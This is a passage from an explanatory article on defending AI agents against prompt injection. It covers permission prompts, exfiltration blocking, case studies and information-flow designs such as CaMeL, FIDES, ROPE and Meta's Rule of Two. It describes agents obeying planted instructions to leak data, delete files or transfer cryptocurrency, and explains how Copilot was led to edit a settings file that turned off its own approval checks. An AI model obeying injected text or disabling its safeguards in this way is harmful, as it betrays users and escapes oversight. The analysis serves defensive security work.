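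We can't tell from the study how carefully people protect their own files. The testers had nothing to lose in an artificial project, which may have made them careless, although knowing they were being evaluated may have had the opposite effect. Anthropic's article doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode or the testers refused, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The planted commands also weren't prompt injections by an attacker who had studied the classifier.

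Anthropic also sells the product that did better, but its evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks off. Permission checks don't protect users who find them annoying enough to turn off. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. Such supervision may catch an agent that has strayed from its task, but a data theft can finish before anyone interrupts.

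Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks, some of them data thefts, into records of real coding sessions. It missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of an earlier version, used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported. An automatic check works better than review by a tired person, but it doesn't provide the guarantee that a closed connection does.

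Prompts may work better when they are rare. OpenAI worries that frequent warnings train people to click through, which is one reason it lets ChatGPT open known public addresses without asking. The Anthropic study measured one dangerous prompt among many routine ones, so it is weak evidence about a user who sees a single warning in a month. When Claude presents a whole plan for approval, users reject 39% of the plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may just dislike the plans, but the difference suggests that people read some requests. Even a rare warning would have to show the risk clearly, and a warning that only displays a web address ending in an encoded string does not.

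### One rule in every product

A vendor also has to apply each block everywhere its model can act. ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps lacked OpenAI's earlier check on web addresses, so an attacker who failed against the website could have succeeded against the same user's phone. Rehberger writes on Embrace The Red that incomplete adoption is the final real-world risk of OpenAI's newer rule, and that he has often seen the same problem in his own security work.

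In May 2026, PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on ChatGPT for Google Sheets. A user imported a sheet that contained instructions in white text and asked ChatGPT to add the sheet's data to a financial model. ChatGPT ran an external script that sent the financial model to the attacker. The attack worked even when the user had turned off automatic edits, which should have made ChatGPT wait for approval.

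A member of OpenAI's security team replied on Hacker News that the company's process for receiving reports had missed this one. OpenAI had not yet found a safe way to contain the assistant's ability to write Apps Script, the code that automates Google's products, so it removed the feature for users. It also promised to review similar features elsewhere so that its defences would be "consistent and effective across the board".

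Other vendors overlooked spreadsheets as a way for data to leak, too. PromptArmor's *AI in Excel and Google Sheets prompt injection and data exfiltration risks* describes how a hidden instruction made Claude for Excel insert a formula that loads an image from a web address containing confidential numbers. A nearly identical attack worked on a spreadsheet from Ramp, a finance company, without any request for approval. Chat products had had the same vulnerability for years, but filters on a chatbot's answers don't inspect spreadsheet formulas.

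Every new product therefore adds to the work of blocking channels. Its engineers have to find each way the product can contact the outside, connect it to the shared check and test it again when the product changes. A single gateway would reduce this work, but it would miss an image that a spreadsheet loads on the user's own computer. Turning a feature off is easier to get right, which helps explain why Lockdown Mode disables so much.

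### Where full blocking is practical

Full blocking works well when the user can gather the material in advance and is the only one who needs to see the result. Marta could upload a contract and ask which clauses are unusual, or have ChatGPT check a budget for errors. A programmer can install a project's packages first and then let an agent fix a failing test offline. Research that relies on older web pages also loses little, because stored copies are often enough.

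Blocking every outbound channel is impractical when an agent has to look up information during the task or change something outside its own environment. An agent can't compare today's prices using pages saved last month, or book a flight without contacting the airline. A programming agent that works with a live online service needs a connection to that service, even if it needs no other.

Many people do both kinds of work, so it is often best to block by task. OpenAI lets users with personal accounts turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. Marta could leave it on for the company's finances and turn it off to plan a trip. But Lockdown Mode does not change ChatGPT's memory, so details remembered from a protected chat could be available in an unprotected one. An injection in the protected chat could also plant an instruction in memory that takes effect in the unprotected one, when the network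 is open. So Marta would also have to turn off memory, or keep the company's finances in a separate account.

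## What harm can an attacker do without taking data out?

Even if Marta's company closed every outbound channel, a planted instruction could still make her agent delete a contract or give her a false account number. Security engineers divide harm into loss of confidentiality (a secret is exposed), integrity (something is made incorrect) and availability (people can't use something). In *Trust No AI* (2024), Rehberger gives examples of all three from real products.

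An outbound block mainly protects secrets, and it can miss some ways of exposing them. Rehberger describes Chat with Code, a ChatGPT plugin that a malicious web page could use to make a user's private GitHub projects public. ChatGPT only had to send GitHub a settings change, so checking the request for private data would have found nothing. OpenAI removed the plugin.

Blocking outbound data protects correctness only when the attack needs to send something out. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that sends phishing links to the user's colleagues. The messages pass the usual tests for forged senders because they come from the user's account. A rule against emailing outsiders would not stop them.

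Attacks on availability often need no outbound channel. Hidden text in an email made Microsoft's Copilot refuse to summarise the email. Rehberger also tried to trap ChatGPT in a loop, using a tool whose output contained an instruction to call the same tool again. OpenAI had foreseen this and allowed only ten calls.

### A deletion order in Amazon's coding assistant

In July 2025 someone planted a destructive prompt in the Amazon Q extension for Visual Studio Code (VS Code), a widely used code editor. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), the person claiming responsibility proposed a change to the extension's public code on 13 July and was then given administrator credentials. Amazon released the altered version four days later. People had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch, but the number who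 received the altered version is unknown.

The prompt instructed Amazon Q to "clean" the system by deleting the user's local files as well as storage, servers and user accounts in AWS, Amazon's cloud service, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025). AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that an access token in the company's build system had overly broad permissions. The attacker used the token to add the code, which the release process then included automatically. A syntax error kept the code from running, so no customer lost anything. The case shows that such a prompt can reach customers, but not whether Amazon Q would have followed it.

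An allowlist would probably not have prevented the deletions. Deleting local files requires no network access, and the commands to delete cloud resources would have gone to Amazon's own servers, which a programmer using Amazon's cloud has to permit. A filter on emails and web pages would also have missed the prompt, because it arrived inside the product.

### A settings change that turned off approvals

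GitHub Copilot normally needed a programmer's approval to run a command, but it could edit project files without approval. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes how Rehberger used this ability to edit files to get around the approval requirement for commands.

1. A programmer asks Copilot about a file that contains the attacker's text.
2. Copilot follows the text and adds a line to a VS Code settings file. The line turns on automatic approval for all of Copilot's tools.
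3. The setting takes effect at once, and Copilot stops asking.
4. Copilot runs the attacker's command.

In one demonstration, the command opened the computer's calculator, a common, harmless way to prove that an attacker can run programs. In another, Copilot downloaded malware that connected to an outside server for instructions. Blocking unknown servers would have stopped the second demonstration but not the first, where the command could have deleted the programmer's files instead of opening the calculator.

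Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in August. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), the official record of the flaw, includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which listed no known exploitation but rated the technical impact "total".

Editing a file is ordinary work for a coding agent, and this edit did no damage until the next step. The approval prompt was supposed to guard the last link, but the agent could switch the prompt off. Rehberger found other files with similar effects, including the settings files of other agents working on the same project and a file that defines tasks for VS Code to run. A guard's settings therefore need to be stored where the agent can't change them.

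Deciding which commands can safely skip approval is also hard. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledges that its coding agents could run commands such as find, grep and echo without confirmation, which exposed them to prompt injection. These commands usually search or display text, but find can also delete files and start other programs.

### Calendar invitations that opened windows

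*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, August 2025) described attacks on Google's Gemini assistants that began with a calendar invitation. The attacker put instructions in the event's title, and Gemini read them when the user asked about upcoming events.

Gemini uses a separate agent for each service, such as Calendar or Google Home, and only a central model may start them. Google intended this to stop a compromised calendar agent from starting another agent. But the calendar agent included the title of an attacker's calendar invitation in its answer to the central model. The title contained an instruction to wait until the user typed something like "thank you" and then use Google Home. When the user thanked Gemini, it opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights, depending on the invitation. Another invitation made Gemini delete a calendar event.

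The researchers tested the attacks only on their own accounts, so nobody was harmed. They graded disruption to the user's daily life by how hard it would be to undo, and graded physical danger separately. They rated a deleted meeting as a minor harm because the user could reschedule it. They rated an open window as a severe danger, even though it is easy to close, because a burglar might enter first.

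They also estimated likelihood by averaging six scores from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker. Most of the attacks needed only a laptop (3), a computer science graduate's skills (2), no particular timing (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day's preparation (3) and a common request from the user (2). The average is

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

which counts as "very likely" on their scale. This measures how easy the attacks were, not how often anyone attempts them. Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risks. Google then added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and better detection. The researchers concluded that such measures could reduce the risks to between very low and medium.

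### Losses in 2026

In May 2026 an attacker stole cryptocurrency through two AI agents, xAI's chatbot Grok and Bankrbot, which makes transfers. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) reports that a message in Morse code on X led them to send 3 billion DRB tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000, from a wallet linked to Grok. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the attacker first gave the wallet a digital collectible that unlocked the transfer tools. Bankr's founder said the wallet was controlled entirely through Grok's account on X. About 80% of the money has been returned, and the rest is in dispute.

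This theft didn't require any secret to leave, so a check for private data in outgoing requests would have missed it. A list of approved recipients or a limit on transfers could have prevented or reduced the loss. An earlier theft of about $105,000 from AiXBT, a trading agent, is weaker evidence of what planted text can do because, as Brodt and colleagues explain, the attacker got into the agent's dashboard and entered the commands there.

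Attackers affected far more people when they took over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which an attacker asks the assistant to link someone else's account to a new email address. The assistant sends a code to that address, and the attacker uses it to reset the password. Attackers defaced the Obama White House account and that of a senior member of the US Space Force. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected by a breach that began on 17 April and that Meta discovered on 31 May. Meta calls its count an upper bound because the real owners may have reset some of the passwords.

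The attackers typed their requests to the assistant themselves, so this was not an indirect injection. Meta says in its *Incident Notification* (2026) that the assistant worked as intended, but that a bug in separate code meant nothing checked whether the new address belonged to the account. That check would have stopped the takeovers whatever the attackers told the assistant, so the case supports deterministic checks on the final action. The attack also reportedly failed against accounts with a second login step.

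Planted instructions on the web are common, but evidence that they cause losses is scarce. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,387 confirmed planted instructions on 11,722 pages, found by searching 1.2 billion web addresses and some additional pages. Many were meant to disrupt or steer a model without stealing anything. The most common told it to return random numbers, and another, found on 1,018 sites, told it to repeat a fixed text indefinitely. About 1,500 were meant to manipulate someone's reputation.

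In 5,200 trials on 13 models, smaller models obeyed up to 8% of the instructions when they received a page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. The researchers searched for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so they would have missed attacks written to look like ordinary text.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes web pages with planted instructions for agents to delete a database, buy a subscription or crash the computer. One page advertising a scam product contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement, though Unit 42 knows of no confirmed success against a working ad reviewer. Google's researchers, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, found commands to delete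 all of a user's files but thought they were unlikely to work. They also found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

### Answers that a person acts on

Suppose the email to Marta contains hidden text saying that a supplier has changed banks. Her agent includes the attacker's account number in its summary, and Marta pays the next invoice to that account through her bank's website. The agent has only read her mail and written a summary, as she asked. Software that can block the agent's payments doesn't stop this one, because Marta makes it herself.

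The software could catch the error in the summary only if it had an independent record of the supplier's real account number. Otherwise the company has to check the account number outside the agent. Marta could call the supplier on a phone number she already had, or a colleague could approve any payment to a new account. Both checks protect the final step but rely on people.

Radware reports that, in its ZombieAgent work, it changed the medical history stored in ChatGPT's memory, which led to harmful and misleading medical advice. Radware gives no further detail, so it is hard to judge how dangerous the advice was. But when a patient follows false advice at home, the decision doesn't pass through any system where a company could check it.

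Rehberger found that vendors all addressed false output with a notice that AI makes mistakes. He adds that citing sources and marking text the model copied unchanged can help. Marta might still be fooled, because the citation would lead her to an email that looked like the supplier's.

An attacker can also make false answers hard to notice by aiming them at one person. Microsoft 365 Copilot has access to the user's name and job title, so an email can contain instructions that take effect only when Copilot processes it for the chief executive. A colleague who tested the same email would get a correct summary.

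When software acts on the answer, engineers can guard that step. For example, an advertising company could require a second check before publishing an advertisement that its AI reviewer approved. But the second check would have to judge whether the advertisement was honest, which is much harder than comparing two email addresses.

### Instructions that wait

Even with an outbound block on, an agent can save an injection that takes effect later, when the block is off. This could happen with Lockdown Mode. Brodt and colleagues point out that an injection stored in a mailbox or document works only if the agent retrieves it again, which becomes less likely as newer material arrives. But if the injection is saved in the agent's own memory, it enters every later conversation.

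OpenAI had tried to separate ChatGPT's memory from outside content. Once ChatGPT had used a connected service such as Gmail, it could not use its memory in the same chat, and it would not open an attacker's web addresses stored in memory. Radware found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then use Gmail. Instructions in a shared file could also change the memory.

Radware's file planted two rules in ChatGPT. The first was to look for an email with a certain subject whenever the user wrote anything, and to follow the instructions in it. The second was to save any sensitive information the user shared. Saving this information sends nothing out, so an outbound block would not stop it. The information stays in memory until a later chat gives the attacker a way to extract it.

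Even rare openings add up. If one chat in 20 has an open channel, and this is independent from chat to chat, the chance of at least one opening in 60 chats is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

Stored instructions can also do harm when the agent has no way to send data out. Rehberger used a prompt injection to save a memory that made ChatGPT refuse all further requests. OpenAI had decided not to make ChatGPT ask the user before saving a memory. Developers could treat saving a memory as a harmful final action in itself, by having the agent ask the user first or by blocking changes to memory while the agent reads outside content.

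### Does every harm have its own last link?

A defender of the last-link strategy can answer that deletions, payments and false memories also have final steps, which code can guard too. OpenAI's comparison of an agent to a support worker with capped refunds supports this. OpenAI recommends giving an agent the same controls a human in its position would be subject to.

A cap on refunds reduces losses but doesn't prevent them. If each customer can receive at most $50 and an attacker can pose as 2,000 customers, the company could lose $100,000. A total limit of $1,000 a day would reduce the daily loss, but the attacker could then use up the day's refunds and leave none for real customers.

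Other actions need different controls.

| Control | How it limits harm | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit or list of approved recipients | The payment system refuses larger or unlisted payments | Repeated small losses, or payments to a wrongly approved recipient |
| Reversible actions | Deleted items stay recoverable, in copies the agent can't delete | Disruption until someone restores them, and harm that can't be undone |
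| Protected branch | The code host refuses to change the main version of a program until another person approves | Flaws the reviewer misses, and administrators who can override the rule |
| Separate credentials | The agent has its own account with fewer permissions than the user | Anything those permissions still allow |
| Confirmation by the user | The agent waits before a sensitive action | Dangerous requests that people approve |

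Several of these controls would apply to the Amazon Q case. With a read-only token, the attacker could not have changed the code. A protected branch might also have stopped the change, unless the attacker's credentials could override the protection. On the customer's side, an agent with its own cloud account and no permission to delete anything could not have removed the servers, even if the planted code had worked.

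Confirmation is the weakest control in the table, since most testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command. It may still be necessary for actions that no better control can limit. Michael Stepankin, a GitHub researcher quoted in The Stack, could reliably trick even the most resistant model he tested in Copilot. He thinks people still need to watch the agent's actions carefully.

The more an agent can do, the more controls it needs. Suppose Marta's agent can create, change and delete things in her email, calendar, files, payment system and memory. Each of these 15 kinds of action needs its own rule, because a safe change to a calendar has little in common with a safe payment. If each rule independently had a 5% chance of a flaw, the probability of at least one flawed rule would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.54. An attacker who wanted money would need a flaw in a payment rule, but one who only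 wanted to cause damage could use a flaw in any rule.

Engineers can't complete such a list for an agent with a shell, because a single command can start almost any program. So they have to limit the files, credentials and network connections available to every command. They also have to consider sequences of actions, because in the Copilot attack a permitted edit removed the safeguard on the next step.

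Engineers can at least put the rules in one place. *Trident* (2026), a proposed design for securing agents, defines the attacker's goal as any tool call outside the permissions the user intended, including payments and calendar changes as well as leaks. Its guarantees depend only on a reference monitor, which is ordinary code that enforces a policy on the agent's actions. This still concentrates on the last link in one sense, because the monitor acts at the final stage and works even if the model has been fooled. But having a single monitor doesn't reduce the work of deciding what every action may do.

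Blocking exfiltration is attractive mainly because it often inconveniences the user little, and guarding every action also gives up that advantage. Marta may not mind if her agent can't load images from unknown servers, but changing files and sending payments may be the reason she uses it. Limiting what the agent can do while it reads a stranger's email, as David C suggests, could prevent leaks, deletions and payments with one rule. That rule would not keep a false account number out of the summary, and neither would *Trident*'s monitor if the agent made no forbidden tool call.

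## Can a system track its data instead of guarding each channel?

Guarding every action an agent can take requires a separate rule for each one. So far, those rules have checked the action itself, such as where a request goes or how large a payment is. The software could instead track the data involved, which security engineers call information-flow control. It would record where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Before the agent acts, it would check what influenced the action and what data the action carries. It can apply the same check to an email, a payment or a deletion, and it doesn't have to recognise an attack.

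*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, traces the approach to a 1976 paper by Dorothy Denning. Its main lesson for agents is that harm can come from what influenced an action, even if the content looks innocent.

### The rule, applied to a contract

Under the basic rule, an action runs only if every recipient may see all the data in it and no untrusted text determined the action. To apply this rule, the software needs a label on each piece of data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a label that records whether the data is trusted and who may read it. When the agent combines several pieces of data, the result is trusted only if every piece is, and only people who may read every piece may read the result.

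Suppose Marta shares a mailbox with her manager, Tom. She asks her agent to summarise the morning's mail and send Tom the summary. In one of the emails, an attacker tells the agent to forward a contract to the attacker's address.

| Data | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Marta's request | Yes | Anyone |
| Email from a supplier | No | Marta, Tom, the supplier |
| Email from the attacker | No | Marta, Tom, the attacker |
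| Contract | Yes | Marta, Tom |

The summary draws on both emails, so it is untrusted, and its readers are

{Marta, Tom, supplier} ∩ {Marta, Tom, attacker} = {Marta, Tom}

If the agent obeys the attacker and tries to forward the contract, the software can block it for either of two reasons. The attacker isn't allowed to read the contract, and the agent decided to send it after reading untrusted text. If the email had told the agent to delete the contract, only the second reason would apply, because a deletion has no recipient. If the software had wrongly labelled the attacker's email as trusted, only the first would apply, but that would be enough to prevent the theft.

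But the rule also blocks Marta's own request. Once the agent has read the mail, untrusted text may have influenced anything it does next, so the software would refuse to send Tom the summary. CaMeL and FIDES, two designs from 2025, solve this by keeping the mail away from the model that chooses the actions.

### CaMeL plans before it reads

Both designs build on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposes using two models. A privileged model plans the work and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

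In CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, the privileged model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a complete program before anyone opens an email. For Marta, the program might be:

```
mail = read_emails("today")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these emails", mail)
send_email("Tom", summary)
```

An interpreter, the software that runs the program, stores the emails under the name "mail" without showing them to the privileged model. The attacker's instruction reaches the quarantined model, which can't open or send anything. No line of the program uses the contract, and the email can't add a line that does. The interpreter also tracks where each value came from, and according to TechSpot, it can block a sensitive action or ask the user to confirm it.

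Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, had seen "alarmingly little progress" in two and a half years and thought CaMeL broke that trend. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that CaMeL completed 67% of tasks on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. They give no figure for an undefended agent.

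A later paper, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), does include that comparison. The researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. An average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, and 0.2% succeeded with CaMeL on every agent. The researchers set no rules about who may see which data, so the improvement came from the fixed plans alone. Most of the improvement was on two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, although the researchers warn that stronger attacks might have worked.

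CaMeL also made the agents less useful, lowering their success rate on a separate benchmark of multi-step professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. One reason is that the privileged model has to write code for handling a tool's output before it has seen any. The researchers had to add full descriptions of what each tool returns to get reasonable results.

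The few attacks that still worked exploited how one agent hands work to another. In a demonstration where every agent ran CaMeL, the user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. A coordinating agent pasted the summary into its message to a second agent, which treated the whole message as its user's instructions. The summary contained an injection, so the second agent's privileged model wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending data between agents separately from instructions, with its labels attached. After that, no attack in their test succeeded.

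### FIDES tracks labels as it goes

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built, chooses its next step after each result, so it doesn't need a complete plan in advance. If a tool returns data that would make the planning model's input untrusted, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about the data.

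FIDES can also restrict the form of the answer. Suppose Marta asks her agent to book a meeting if any email requests one. The planning model needs only a yes or no, which can't carry a new instruction. The company's rules could therefore let the agent act on it, with a quarantined model extracting the time and participants. An attacker could still cause an unwanted meeting, but couldn't get a file deleted. If the planning model instead reads the whole email, its input becomes untrusted, and the software blocks any later action that could do harm.

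Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table includes only the attacks they judged to be real successes, and its completion rates are from runs without attacks.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent, rule enforced | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 42% |
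| FIDES, rule not enforced | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% | 61% |
| FIDES, rule enforced | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 50% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent restricted by the same rule, but its completion rate was 34 percentage points lower than the undefended agent's. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, its lead over the restricted agent grew to 16%.

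The zeros also partly reflect how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company has to decide which data to trust without a list of the attacks. The researchers also did not count attacks that changed only the text of a message and not the agent's actions. By that standard, a false account number in Marta's summary would not be a successful attack.

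*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, argues that comparisons with an undefended agent are unfair. Real products ask the user before risky actions, so one that matched the undefended agent's completion rate would interrupt the user often. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action completed 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks without an interruption. FIDES completed 50.1% without one, and Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planning model is given the rules, completed 59.1%.

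Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a piece of text as trusted. If a harmless email lists ten things to do, the user can approve the email once instead of approving each action. But if the user overlooks an injection in the email, Prudentia treats the injection as trusted too. The researchers assume that users approve only harmless requests, but most testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous one.

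### Six patterns for narrower agents

A developer doesn't need a full labelling system to keep untrusted text from choosing actions. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current language models. Their paper, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes six ways to build more limited agents. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action.

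| Pattern | What the developer does | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Lets the model pick from fixed actions but never shows it the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | Has the model fix its list of actions before it reads outside text | Change what an action contains, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | Gives each document to a separate model that has no tools and can return only a limited answer | Falsify the answer about that document |
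| Dual LLM | Separates the model that plans from the model that reads | Falsify the reading model's text |
| Code, then execute | Has the model write a program first, as in CaMeL | Change the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Removes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into a query | Influence the query |

The last pattern deals with injections in the user's own prompt. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add text demanding a large discount. The chatbot turns the message into a database search, and the software deletes the message before the chatbot writes its answer.

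Map-reduce would suit Marta's mail. If one quarantined model summarises all the emails, the attacker's email could make it copy a confidential email into the summary as part of an image address. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each email, so the one reading the attacker's email would have nothing confidential to copy. But the summaries could still contain false statements, and the developer would have to keep them from influencing a later model that has tools.

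### ROPE lets the task decide whom to trust

A fixed plan fails when the user wants outside text to determine what happens next. For example, Marta might ask her agent to pay an invoice using the account number in Alice's email. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes setting the rules separately for each task.

1. Before the agent reads anything, a model looks at Marta's request and decides which sources may supply each sensitive value. Here the account number may come from Marta's request or from Alice's email address.
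2. As the agent works, ordinary code notes where each text came from. It relies on information that the email system has verified, such as the sender's address, and ignores what the text claims about itself.
3. Before the payment, the code checks that the exact account number appears in a permitted source. If it appears only in a stranger's email, the code refuses the payment.

The check doesn't depend on the wording of the stranger's email, so rewording the email can't change the decision. The agent can also change its plan halfway through, as long as the sensitive values come from permitted sources.

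Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks that often require an agent to replan as it works. With GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 49.6% of the time without a defence and 0.3% with ROPE. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 46.7% without a defence to 36.7% with ROPE. Among the other defences with a low attack success rate, the best completed 18.3%. CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models tested. This may be partly due to the setup, because CaMeL does badly without full descriptions of what the tools return.

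ROPE allowed 51 successful attacks in about 3,400 attempts across AgentDyn and AgentDojo. In 23 of them, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel to the user, which involved no tool call. In 21, it put the attacker's content into something it was allowed to send, such as a phishing link in a message to a colleague the user had named. In the other seven, the user had allowed a sensitive value to come from text that anyone could write.

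ROPE stops attacks by refusing data that an attacker could have written, but this also blocks some legitimate work. In one task, the user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, and the account number appeared only in the bill. ROPE refused the payment because an attacker could have written the bill. It blocked 83 harmless tasks in this way. ROPE could accept the account number if the electricity company's system confirmed it. Otherwise, ROPE cannot use the number's origin to distinguish a real bill from a forged one.

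ROPE also checks only half of the basic rule. It controls where a recipient's address comes from but not whether that recipient may see the message. If Marta asks the agent to email Alice, an injection could still make the agent include the contract in the email.

### Meta's Rule of Two

A simpler approach labels the whole session instead of each piece of data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

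- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

Changing state means altering something outside the model, for example by deleting a file or making a payment. An agent that needs all three properties must be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions.

Unlike Willison's lethal trifecta, the Rule of Two covers state changes as well as communication, because Meta also wants to prevent disruption and actions forced on the user. An agent that can read strangers' emails and delete the company's files therefore needs supervision even if it can't send anything out.

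Meta describes three ways for an email assistant to follow the rule. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A. It could run without access to private data or sensitive systems, which removes B. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, which limits C and is the only one of the three options that breaks the last link.

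This works only if sessions have clear boundaries. Meta defines a new session as one with a fresh context window, so the model's input contains none of the earlier text. But if the agent has a long-term memory, an injection saved in one session can return in a later one, as Radware showed with ChatGPT. A session that reads such a memory has property A even if the agent opens no new email.

### Removing private data at the start

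Removing B has the advantage that, unlike blocking outbound channels, it doesn't require anyone to find every channel. If Marta's agent researches suppliers on the web without access to her mail or files, it doesn't matter whether Bing relays its requests or a DNS lookup escapes the sandbox, because the agent has nothing secret to send as long as Marta keeps secrets out of her request. Meta describes a similar research assistant, whose browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logged-in accounts.

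The approach also requires removing access to sensitive systems, because an agent with no private files can still do damage if it can spend the company's money. Even without access to private files or sensitive systems, an agent could post spam or return false information about a supplier.

Many tasks require private data. An assistant can't summarise Marta's mail without reading it, for example. But the agent may not need the data throughout the task. Meta suggests that an agent could first research on the open web and then switch permanently to internal systems with outside communication turned off. Anything it picked up on the web would still be in its input, so it could write a misleading report, or damage an internal system if it had permission to change it. The order matters because an agent that read the private files first would carry their contents onto the web.

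### Who assigns the labels

A deterministic check is only as good as its labels. Some labels are easy to assign. For example, an email's permitted readers can be its sender and recipients. Others require judgement, such as whether to trust a shared document that 40 employees and two contractors can edit. If the company labels the document as trusted, one contractor can attack everyone who uses it. If the company labels it as untrusted, the agent can't act on the company's own instructions in it.

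For ROPE, Claude Opus 4.8 listed the sensitive values and default rules for each set of tools, and the researchers then reviewed the lists. The guarantee doesn't cover a harmful tool that the list omits. Each tool in CaMeL has its own rules, so Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of tools may end up with duplicated and inconsistent ones. Leaving a label outdated is the same kind of mistake as leaving the expired domain in Salesforce's CSP.

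Labels also tend to become too restrictive. A report that draws on 20 documents can go only to people who may read all 20, even if it contains nothing confidential. Someone then has to decide when to relax the label. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) says that the field still needs good rules for doing this safely and that tracking can slow an agent considerably.

### What escapes through choices and timing

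Costa and colleagues guarantee only that secret data will not flow directly into an action that outsiders can see. An agent can still reveal a secret by choosing between permitted actions. Suppose Marta tells it to invite one supplier to a meeting if a contract is worth more than a million dollars and another supplier if it isn't. The invitation contains nothing from the contract, but a recipient who knows the rule learns whether the contract is worth more than a million dollars.

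Tallam and Miller give an example in which a program requests the same web page once for each unit of a secret number. Each request is harmless on its own, but anyone who can read the server's log can count the requests and learn the number. An error that occurs only for certain secrets can leak one bit, and the time an operation takes can also leak information. A fixed plan limits these leaks because the attacker can't add a loop or a branch to it, but the plan may already contain one.

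A stricter rule could stop the agent from doing anything visible to outsiders after it has read a secret. Costa and colleagues think this would be too restrictive.

### Separation in current products

The results for CaMeL, FIDES and ROPE come from benchmarks. Kolluri and colleagues describe products that rely on the user's approval instead. For example, GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code runs read-only tools without asking but needs approval for the others.

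Some products separate data from decisions in simpler ways. Codex's cloud service removes passwords before the agent starts, which takes away part of property B. Anthropic keeps tool results away from auto mode's classifier, although the main model still reads them. OpenAI's attempt to separate ChatGPT's memory from Gmail failed because it depended on which of the two ChatGPT used first. Labels would have worked in either order because they stay with the data.

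### A better check in the same place

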